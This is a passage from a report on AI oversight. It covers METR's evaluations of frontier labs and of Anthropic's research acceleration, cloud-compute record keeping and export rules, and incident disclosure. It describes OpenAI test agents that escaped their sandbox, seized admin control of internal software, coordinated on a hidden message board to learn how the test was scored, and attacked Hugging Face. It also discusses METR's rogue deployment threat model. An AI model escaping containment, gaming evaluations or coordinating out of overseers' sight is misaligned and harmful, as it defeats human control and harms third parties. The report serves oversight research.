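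Good tests are also becoming expensive. A client asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark, based on serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the company would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. He said one frontier developer told him that its model could use the open internet to find new flaws, but this would do little to meet the aim of building the test responsibly.

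Longer evaluations would also burden developers, because they can delay a release and staff have to supervise the evaluators. The model may also change so much during a 20-day evaluation that the tested version is no longer the one customers get.

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, thinks the days before a release are the wrong time to test, because a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a pre-release evaluation, which supports his argument. If he is right, evaluators have to examine what goes on inside the company, whether or not a product is about to launch.

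### METR's review of four companies

In early 2026, METR worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers 16 February to 16 March.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. The company also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which parts of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR combined the results with tests of public models and published research in one report on the industry.

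METR did not need the companies' approval to publish that final report. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments. Under some earlier arrangements, METR had to submit its evaluation reports for approval, so this gave it more independence.

METR organised the evidence by means, motive and opportunity: what harmful actions the agents could take, whether they might attempt them, and whether the attempts could succeed against the company's safeguards. It concluded that internal agents plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against efforts to find it and shut it down. It expected that robustness to grow substantially within months and tentatively planned a second round for late 2026. The conclusion is about what agents could have done,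 not whether any of them did it.

METR acknowledges that any company could leave the exercise without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its information. Four participants stayed and are named, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth began and withdrew. If one did, it may have left because of staff time or legal concerns, but it may also have left because its results looked bad. A silent exit could therefore make the industry look safer than it is.

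The companies could also redact or anonymise any of their non-public information. METR noted this only where it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it says some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It gives a general assurance that readers are missing nothing else important, but acknowledges that this depends on its own judgment of what is important.

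METR also tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the central question. Leaving out a weak claim is ordinary good practice, but the lack of comparisons is a serious loss for readers outside the companies, who cannot tell from an industry average which of the four has the poorest control over its agents. METR defends its conclusions despite these concessions and says that future assessments need clearer disclosure standards.

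### Two reviews of Anthropic's research

METR has looked more closely at Anthropic than it could in its industry report. In two of its reviews, it took opposite approaches to much the same question: how far AI was taking over or speeding up the company's own research. The answer affects how quickly more dangerous models will arrive.

In May 2026 METR reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had published in February. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. A survey of how staff used the model had too few respondents and answer options that were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". In its argument, Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up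 research a great deal before automating it completely.

METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low had it relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It accepted that conclusion for other reasons, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports of the model automating any key field. The risk report also drew on internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic had not published. METR knew some of this material from earlier work, but an updated version of its review states that METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

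METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes the evaluators' own measurement as well as their assessment of the company's argument. They worked from 12 August to 29 October with data on training, computing and models that Anthropic had not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team amounted to about two and a half full-time staff and held about 15 interviews.

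METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's index of benchmark results, the rate was 1.9 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall uncertainty was wider, and it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, and it attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, mostly through its use as an assistant to human researchers.

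The index could exaggerate the gain, because it measures tasks that are easy to check. Bot Mutiny also notes that METR got a figure of only 1.4 when it included other developers' models. The doubling is therefore a best estimate with considerable uncertainty.

Outsiders could hardly have made this estimate, because much of the evidence came from models they did not know about. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace, thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). thezvi also reports that the results surprised METR's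 staff, one of whom had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

But readers cannot see most of the evidence either. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of what METR had found most informative. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress, according to thezvi, so readers cannot form their own view of them. METR had seen no sign of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in this.

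Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he called the drivers of the speed-up commercially sensitive and said that publishing them could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risk that METR is worried about. This is a good reason to withhold research techniques, even though it also suits Anthropic's business.

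Keeping techniques from competitors is a weaker defence of how Anthropic described the pace of its research in August. In its public risk report, the company wrote that AI was speeding up that research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just under two in the private version and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Writing "roughly two" in the public report would have given competitors no technique to copy.

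METR also published a companion review of that August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR said the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. METR could know how the two versions differed only because it had access to both.

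The November assessment rests on much better evidence than the May review, but readers could not check all of the evidence in either case. Anthropic had published only a summary of the survey that METR criticised in May, so readers could not look up the individual answers. In October the company's staff estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because the staff had answered with little effort and because a gain for one person does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR had benchmark scores from unreleased models for its own estimate. Most people have neither the data nor the skill to interpret it, so they have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks they should.

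### Who controls publication

Evaluators and developers argued over redactions for much of autumn 2026. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But both companies were seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). The companies feared that evaluators working on their premises could take secrets to a rival. One proposal was for company employees to watch the evaluators at work.

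Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said that it sought only the redaction of confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether there had been major redactions. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that can bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are common in the technology industry, but here the confidential information may be the evidence that a model is dangerous.

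Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR. Reuters describes three tiers. Evaluators in the first carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, started in this tier. Evaluators in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR is in the third tier, with publication rights similar to those in the second and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

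Anthropic says that under these terms it cannot veto METR's findings and can require only "narrowly defined" redactions. These terms limit redactions more tightly than those of METR's acceleration study, which, as McCandlish pointed out, began well before the new arrangement and is separate from it. How much more tightly depends on the definition, and if it includes information that might help a competitor, Anthropic could make many of the same cuts again. Because METR has the right to object in public, readers can at least learn that it considers a cut unjustified.

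In September, more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. METR proposed its own terms the day before Anthropic's announcement, including private interviews with staff and openness about limits on access. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI executives and President Trump signed the same autumn, commits companies to independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work.

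### What voluntary access is worth

Voluntary access has gone deeper than the disclosure laws described so far. California and New York receive only summaries of internal risks, while METR has read raw chains of thought, interviewed researchers and compared the private version of a risk report with the public one. METR also assessed four companies in a single month without waiting for a statute, and the terms of publication improved from one project to the next.

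Trust makes some of this possible, because a company may well speak more openly to a nonprofit that cannot fine it than to an official who can. The evaluator also has to be good at keeping secrets. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, with code names for unreleased models at the most restricted end. Companies have reason to worry about leaks. METR's *Updates* records two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes that they reached no sensitive information.

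METR's main weakness is that it depends on AI companies for access to unreleased models, which donors cannot provide. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". METR depends less on them for money. It is funded mostly by donations, takes no payment from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. In the six months to August 2026 it raised commitments of about $71 million. However, its tests are expensive to run, and it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies it assesses.

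There is direct evidence that depending on developers affects what evaluators write. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships affected how it designed the four-company review and how hard it fought over redactions, and it described a similar pressure in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. But METR also said publicly in May that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and Anthropic gave it more access afterwards. In November it said that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration. Dependence seems to have softened METR's tone and discouraged comparisons more than it changed the main findings. An evaluator with less money and a weaker reputation, or one that needs approval to publish, might find it harder to be so blunt.

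The larger problem is that evaluators who depend on invitations cannot inspect developers that do not invite them, which is one argument for mandatory audits. The companies in METR's industry report, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, also received the four highest grades in the Future of Life Institute's summer index. Some overlap is expected because the index rewards disclosure, but it means that evaluators have learned most about the companies that already publish the most. METR's report contains no internal evidence from xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral, which all received an F in the index.

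## What do cloud providers know about AI training and use?

Outside evaluators can examine a developer's models only if the developer gives them access. Cloud providers, however, have to know who rents their chips and for how long in order to bill them. A provider may therefore know that a customer has carried out a huge training run even if the customer never announces it, but it usually knows very little about the resulting model.

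### What a provider can see

Cloud providers keep most of their records for ordinary business reasons. To bill a customer, a provider needs the customer's name and payment details, the type and number of chips used, and the hours of use. It also tracks power use, network traffic and hardware performance to keep its data centres running. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) assessed which questions about a customer a provider could answer from such data.

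Cloud providers can probably use technical data to tell a training run from the running of an existing model, even where the bills look alike. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step for weeks, constantly exchanging data with one another but very little with the outside world. A chatbot service exchanges data with its users, and this traffic rises during the day and falls at night. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably make the distinction for very large jobs, but they list disguised training runs as an unsolved problem.

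| Question about a customer | What the provider has to go on | Can it answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Who is renting the chips? | Account and payment details | Usually, if it checks identities carefully |
| How many chips, and for how long? | Billing records | Yes |
| Is the customer training a model or running one? | Network and hardware measurements | Probably, for very large jobs |
| How much computing did the job use? | Chip-hours and hardware measurements | Approximately |
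| What data and code did the customer use? | Nothing, without access to the customer's files | No |
| Did the customer test the model for dangerous abilities, and what did it find? | Nothing, without access to the customer's files | No |

Confidential computing might eventually let providers answer more of these questions. The chip runs the customer's program in a sealed area that the provider cannot read, then produces a signed record of what it ran. A developer could use this record to prove, without showing anyone the model, that it had run a particular evaluation. Heim and colleagues say the method needs more research before providers could offer it for this purpose.

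### Rented chips and in-house chips

A provider's records are an independent check on a developer only if the two are separate companies. Google rents out computing through Google Cloud and also trains the Gemini models, so it is its own provider for Gemini. Meta has also built data centres mainly for its own use. Such companies still need internal records of which team used which chips, but no separate company holds billing records for that use.

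Some developers fall between these cases. In 2024 OpenAI relied on Microsoft for computing, and Anthropic relied on Amazon and Google. All three providers had also invested in the developer they served, so they had a financial reason not to cause it trouble.

Heim and colleagues argue that a company should not escape record-keeping duties by calling its computing internal. A law could make Google keep the same records on its own AI teams as on its customers. But the records would still come from the company under scrutiny, so a regulator would need an auditor or another source to check them.

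Electricity use is one such source. The 40,000 chips in the example below would need tens of megawatts. In the EU, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must already report their energy use and data traffic, whether or not they rent the chips out. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Power figures can show that a company has a very large cluster of chips and whether it is busy, but not what the chips are doing.

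### Estimating the size of a training run

A provider that knows the number of chips and the hours can estimate how much computing a training run used:

total FLOP = chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved

The peak is the chip's maximum speed. Real training runs fall well short of it, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

Suppose a developer rents 40,000 chips for 90 days. Each has a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, and the developer achieves 40% of that. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is

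40,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

This is above California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

The provider knows exactly which chips the customer rented and for how many hours, but it has to measure or guess what share of their peak speed the customer used. At 30%, the same rental comes to 0.93 × 10^26 FLOP, below the threshold, and at 50% it comes to about 1.6 × 10^26. The peak also depends on the number format, which the customer chooses. Many AI chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The provider can therefore use billing data to identify a very large run, but not to determine whether a run near the threshold exceeds it.

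If the developer splits the work equally between two providers, each sees about 6 × 10^25 FLOP and has no reason to think the total is above 10^26. Running one job across distant sites is technically awkward, and Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that large training runs still needed all their chips in one place. But the developer could train with one provider for 45 days, then copy the half-trained model to the other and train there for another 45.

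Splitting the run does not change the developer's legal duties, because California's threshold applies to the total, which the developer knows. But no provider would notice if the developer failed to report the run. Heim and colleagues suggest standardising providers' reports and adding them up. This is easy if the developer used the same name with each provider, but if it rented through two subsidiaries, somebody would first have to find out who owned them.

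### Proposals to use providers as a source

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require companies that rent out computing to identify their customers, as banks must. The requirement would apply above a threshold set in total operations, which providers can work out from the chip-hours they bill. Providers would verify the customer's identity, watch for fraud, keep records and tell the Commerce Department about customers that matched a "high-risk" profile. The government would review the threshold regularly as training methods became more efficient.

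Egan and Heim wanted early warning of major advances in AI. They also wanted to close a gap in the controls on chip exports to China, since Chinese companies could rent chips that they were not allowed to buy. They considered cloud access easier to control than exports, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, but an exporter can't recall a chip after shipping it. In a footnote, they added that checking customers' legal identity could stop a rogue AI system from renting chips to run copies of itself.

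In March 2024, Heim and colleagues proposed a larger role for providers, who would keep records, protect models from theft, check customers' claims about their computing and, in some cases, refuse service. For example, if a developer said it had used its chips to train several small models, none above the threshold, the provider would compare this with its own measurements and refer any mismatch to the regulator. The provider could also withhold chips for a very large run until the developer proved that it had notified the government.

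The paper proposes that providers keep records but release most details only if a regulator or court has a legal right to them, for instance after an accident. Providers would have to report only a few events without being asked, such as a very large training run. Record keeping is the easiest part of the proposal to defend, because most of the data already exist and few of them would leave the company. Refusing service is riskier, because a provider that wrongly decided a customer was training an unreported model could stop a lawful project worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

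*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a more promising idea for data centres that developers own. Auditors would receive anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres and might also send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but nothing about the computation, and inspectors could later compare the results with the usage reports. Because the puzzles come from the auditor, the method relies less on the owner's honesty.

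### What became of the US reporting rules

The United States came close to collecting many of these records. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP and required reports on data centres capable of more than 10^20 FLOP per second. The developer in the example would have had to report the run, but nobody would have had to report the data centre, because the 40,000 chips have a combined peak of 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second.

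The order also called for cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. It did not extend this to American customers, who included most of the leading developers. Heim and colleagues recommended adding them, at least for runs above the threshold.

In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed detailed rules on reporting and customer identification. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) noted that many of the order's rules nevertheless remained in place until the agencies withdrew them. The 2024 proposals appear never to have become binding, though their formal status is unclear. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the order's reporting requirement as revoked.

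Export controls offered the US government another way to learn about cloud customers. In October 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, opened a scheme that let approved data centres abroad receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, their operators might have to provide detailed information about their customers (Export Compliance Daily, 2024).

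In January 2025 BIS also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. In May BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes the guidance that BIS published instead. In that guidance, BIS warned chip suppliers to watch for data centres training models for Chinese companies, because the models might have military or intelligence uses. BIS formally repealed both the rule and the data-centre scheme in November 2026, when it introduced a new control on rented computing.

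### The November 2026 rule on remote access

By then, renting chips to Chinese companies had become a large business. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became major importers of advanced AI chips as the United States tightened its controls on China. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, aims to stop companies from countries of concern from using American chips in this way. (The official text speaks of "Super Intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, following an executive order.)

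The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know the centre gives these companies more than a set amount of computing power. An operator that already has the chips also needs a licence before it starts providing more than that amount. Operators that served these companies before the rule took effect have until 17 February 2027 to get one, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

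The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that BIS uses for chips. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, puts this at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The limit applies to capacity at any one time, whereas the thresholds in AI safety laws apply to the total computing used to train a model. At the speed and efficiency assumed in the example above, 750 chips would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The rule therefore covers customers far smaller than a frontier developer.

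It also creates new records, most of which concern the ownership and location of chips.

| Record | Who supplies it | Who receives it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | The overseas data centre | The chip supplier, which must keep the information and be able to produce it | How the data centre screens customers, and whether restricted owners control any of them |
| Licence applications | The chip supplier or data-centre operator | BIS | The planned shipment or service |
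| Monthly reports on certain chips for US-owned companies in five countries | The chip supplier | BIS | The parties and their parent companies, destination, other users, product, quantity, processing performance and date |
| Claims for the recommender exemption | The company using the exemption | BIS | Why the computing serves only to recommend products or content |

The five countries are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips for US-owned companies there do not need the new licence if the supplier files the monthly reports. If an American developer installed 40,000 chips in Malaysia, BIS could learn the number from a report and calculate that the chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 72 days, but the report would not show whether the developer had started one.

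Chip suppliers have a strong incentive to collect the customer checks, because not asking doesn't protect them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that if a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use.

Data centre operators may also have to ask what their customers do with the chips. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the restriction can apply even if the direct customer is not Chinese, for example if that customer trains a model for a Chinese company or provides one to it. Operators may have to change their contracts to get this information. The information would not show whether the model was dangerous, and the rule does not require any report to include safety tests. The reports go to BIS, which is concerned with who gets American technology, not to CAISI, the federal centre that tests frontier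 models.

Lawyers also doubt that BIS has the power to regulate rented computing. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had told companies its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, and that the agency had supported a bill to give it this power. BIS now maintains that some of these arrangements were already illegal. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such assertions contestable. According to Holland & Knight, BIS has told companies to come forward if they broke the earlier rule as the agency now interprets it. If they do, BIS will learn about past rentals too, but companies that expect to win in court have little reason to come forward.

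### What computing records miss

Records of training runs don't show how much a finished model improves when developers let it use more computing for each answer. Ansari gives the example of an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training if the model had to answer in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it could use more computing per answer. A provider can measure this extra computing, but none of the EU, US and UK thresholds that Ansari reviewed includes it. Egan and Heim's earlier scheme also left it out.

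In January 2025 Caputo argued that larger training runs might soon stop producing much better models. Training records are still useful because a run above 10^26 FLOP shows that a company has exceptional resources. But a provider that watched only the size of Anthropic's training runs could have missed the acceleration that METR found, which faster growth in training compute did not cause.

The computing behind distillation, which means training on another model's outputs, is also hard to count. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model had cost less than $6 million to develop. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, object that this left out the cost of R1, the more powerful model from which V3 had learned. If a developer rented chips only for the distilled model, its cloud provider would see a small run and could not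 tell how much computing had gone into the original. When the original belongs to another company, even the developer may not know the figure. Casper and colleagues would let the developer make a reasonable estimate and explain the method.

Casper and colleagues would not count the computing used to develop models that anyone can download for free, because the figures are often impossible to find and the models' abilities are already available to everyone. But a small amount of further training can greatly change what a capable model does, and it may take so few chips that no cloud provider would notice. If the user runs the resulting model on their own computer, no cloud provider is involved. Casper and colleagues do suggest counting models that the same developer released recently, perhaps within the previous six months. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model and restart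 the count from zero.

Two honest people can calculate different computing totals even for a single training run on rented chips. Casper and colleagues want developers to count all the computing that went into a project, including failed attempts, the production of training data and discarded versions. The Frontier Model Forum had recommended leaving out discarded versions and repeated calculations. If a quarter of the computing in the 90-day example went into discarded versions, the total would be 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP by the broader method, which is above California's threshold, and 0.93 × 10^26 by the narrower one, which is below it.

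The provider's figure will often be higher than the developer's because the bill includes every hour of chip time, useful or not. A mismatch therefore does not prove that the developer lied. Casper and colleagues propose that developers file itemised accounts with reasons for each estimate and exemption. An auditor could then check whether the items, including those the developer left out of its total, add up to roughly the chip-hours on the bill.

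### Confidentiality and cost

Customers have good reason to keep even basic computing records private. A rival who learned that a developer had doubled its chips could guess that it was planning a larger model. Providers already have this information about their own customers, and some providers compete with those customers. Google, for example, has supplied computing to Anthropic while developing Gemini. Pooling records to detect training runs split across providers could spread the information further if each provider saw what the others' customers were doing. Sending the records to a government office that added them up would be safer. Egan and Heim also ask the government to explain what providers may share without breaking competition law.

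American law already protects some of these records, as the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, pointed out when it objected to the proposed customer-identification rule (CDT, 2024). Most of the providers the rule covered also came under the Stored Communications Act, which generally prevents them from giving customer records to the government without a legal order or another exception.

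Heim and colleagues reply to privacy concerns that frontier AI involves only a few large companies, and that laws such as the EU's data protection regulation mainly protect individuals. This does not answer CDT's objection, because the American act protects business customers too. A new law could create an exception, and the conflict would be smaller if providers released detailed records only when a court or regulator required them. Heim and colleagues also warn that some proposals are too broad and that governments could misuse the information.

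Monitoring how people use models would raise greater privacy problems than monitoring training, because records of individual requests could reveal what millions of people had asked, while a record of a training run concerns only one company. Ansari considers the law on monitoring use underdeveloped. Providers could avoid the worst privacy problems by recording only the total amount of computing a developer uses to run its models, which would show the scale of use without the content of any conversation.

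The cost of compliance depends mainly on how many customers a rule covers. Egan and Heim reasonably argue that their scheme would cost little, since it uses billing data that providers already hold and applies only to customers with enormous training runs. By contrast, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects the November 2026 rule, with its limit of about 750 chips, to be onerous. Operators will have to measure processing performance across all their customers, work out which of their sites count as linked, and investigate their customers' customers. The rule is also unclear about whether operators must add together the computing they supply to separate restricted companies.

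Strict rules could also drive customers to providers in countries with weaker rules, and those providers would then hold the records. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese use of American cloud services partly because it would take business from US providers and push China to develop its own alternatives. Heim and colleagues consider international adoption essential for the same reason. The November rule avoids part of the problem because it applies to American chips wherever they are, but it does not cover a data centre that uses only Chinese chips made without American technology.

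## Who learns of an AI incident, and when?

Cloud providers keep records routinely, but an incident creates new ones, usually at both the developer and the affected organisation. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the two companies didn't discover that they were investigating the same event until a week after the attack ended. In other cases that year, the affected organisation noticed nothing until the developer contacted it almost three months later.

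### Two investigations of one attack

OpenAI was running the ExploitGym test on two models with reduced safeguards: GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that it never planned to release. On 8 July, some of the agents left their test environment and reached the public internet. Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the attacking agents' actions, dated 9 to 13 July, according to the company's timeline as quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

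OpenAI had warnings well before that. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, that an internal team saw agents reach the internet without permission around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of a piece of internal software. They shut the software down and revoked the agents' credentials, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet realise that the agents were communicating with one another, or why this mattered. OpenAI concedes that some of these early signals could have triggered a faster response.

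Six weeks before the attack, some OpenAI staff had seen part of the problem, but nobody with the authority to stop the tests had pieced it together. Asking when "OpenAI" knew is therefore a little misleading.

Hugging Face found the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring and made it public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system and said that the company had informed law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible, but suggested either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight model (one that anyone can download). Both guesses were wrong, as the attack came from a developer's own safety test, which few people would have suspected.

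Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial frontier models, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from someone planning one, and blocked the requests. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. It still finished the analysis in hours, when such work would normally take days.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own research systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert. At first they saw no connection to Hugging Face.

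They found the connection on 20 July. The files the agents had left behind included Hugging Face credentials, which OpenAI asked the company to cancel. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to the attack. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that OpenAI had just identified as the agents' storage site. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this discovery his favourite detail of the affair. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

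Once the two companies compared their evidence, they saw in less than a day that it matched. But the comparison depended a good deal on luck. A separate attack on OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert of 19 July, six days after the last action that Hugging Face recovered. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to investigate. Hugging Face had the server name, but the name alone could have meant that OpenAI was another victim.

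The public learned the details gradually. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had given the exact date of the attack. Hugging Face published the dates three days later in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) added to its original announcement that the agents had also used accounts on four other services during the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for OpenAI to release the details of the attack so that others could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). SC Media reported from a security conference that OpenAI was still using AI in August to work through more than seven billion log entries.

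### What each investigator had

OpenAI also invited people from two AI safety nonprofits to its offices: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days there over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its technical report, which they had not seen in advance.

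OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. The investigators found that about 1,200 used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined the attack. In July OpenAI had said that the models broke in to obtain test solutions, but the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

| Investigator | What it had | What it lacked | When it published |
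|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own platform logs, and logs from an outside machine that the agents had used | The agents' instructions and reasoning, and at first the identity of the models | 16 and 27 July |
| OpenAI | The agents' instructions, reasoning and messages, and its own system logs | Hugging Face's record of the intrusion, until the companies compared evidence | 21 July and 26 August |
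| METR and Redwood Research | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and the contents of the main message board | Direct access to OpenAI's systems, any access to the main model, and almost all records from outside the week of the attack | 26 August |
| Parse, Palisade Research and others | More than 80,000 pieces of code that the agents had left on public web services | The agents' reasoning, and in many cases evidence that the code had worked | 25 September |

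The investigators could read unredacted reasoning and spoke at some length to nine OpenAI researchers, but OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, so the investigators mostly examined a single week. They could not look into the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's response or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

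Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that the outside investigation had covered only a small part of what happened, and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably better evidence of how serious the incident was and whether the company was fixing the problem. OpenAI's report covers that attack and the events since May, but in less depth, and no outside investigator has published a check of that account.

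OpenAI originally invited the team for two days. On the first visit, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team pointed out gaps in this sample, and for the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, some of which were already in the first set. Cotra told The Indian Express that the team learned about the complex way the agents had organised themselves only on its last day there. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the published account would have been based on about a fifth of the transcripts and would probably have missed some of the main findings.

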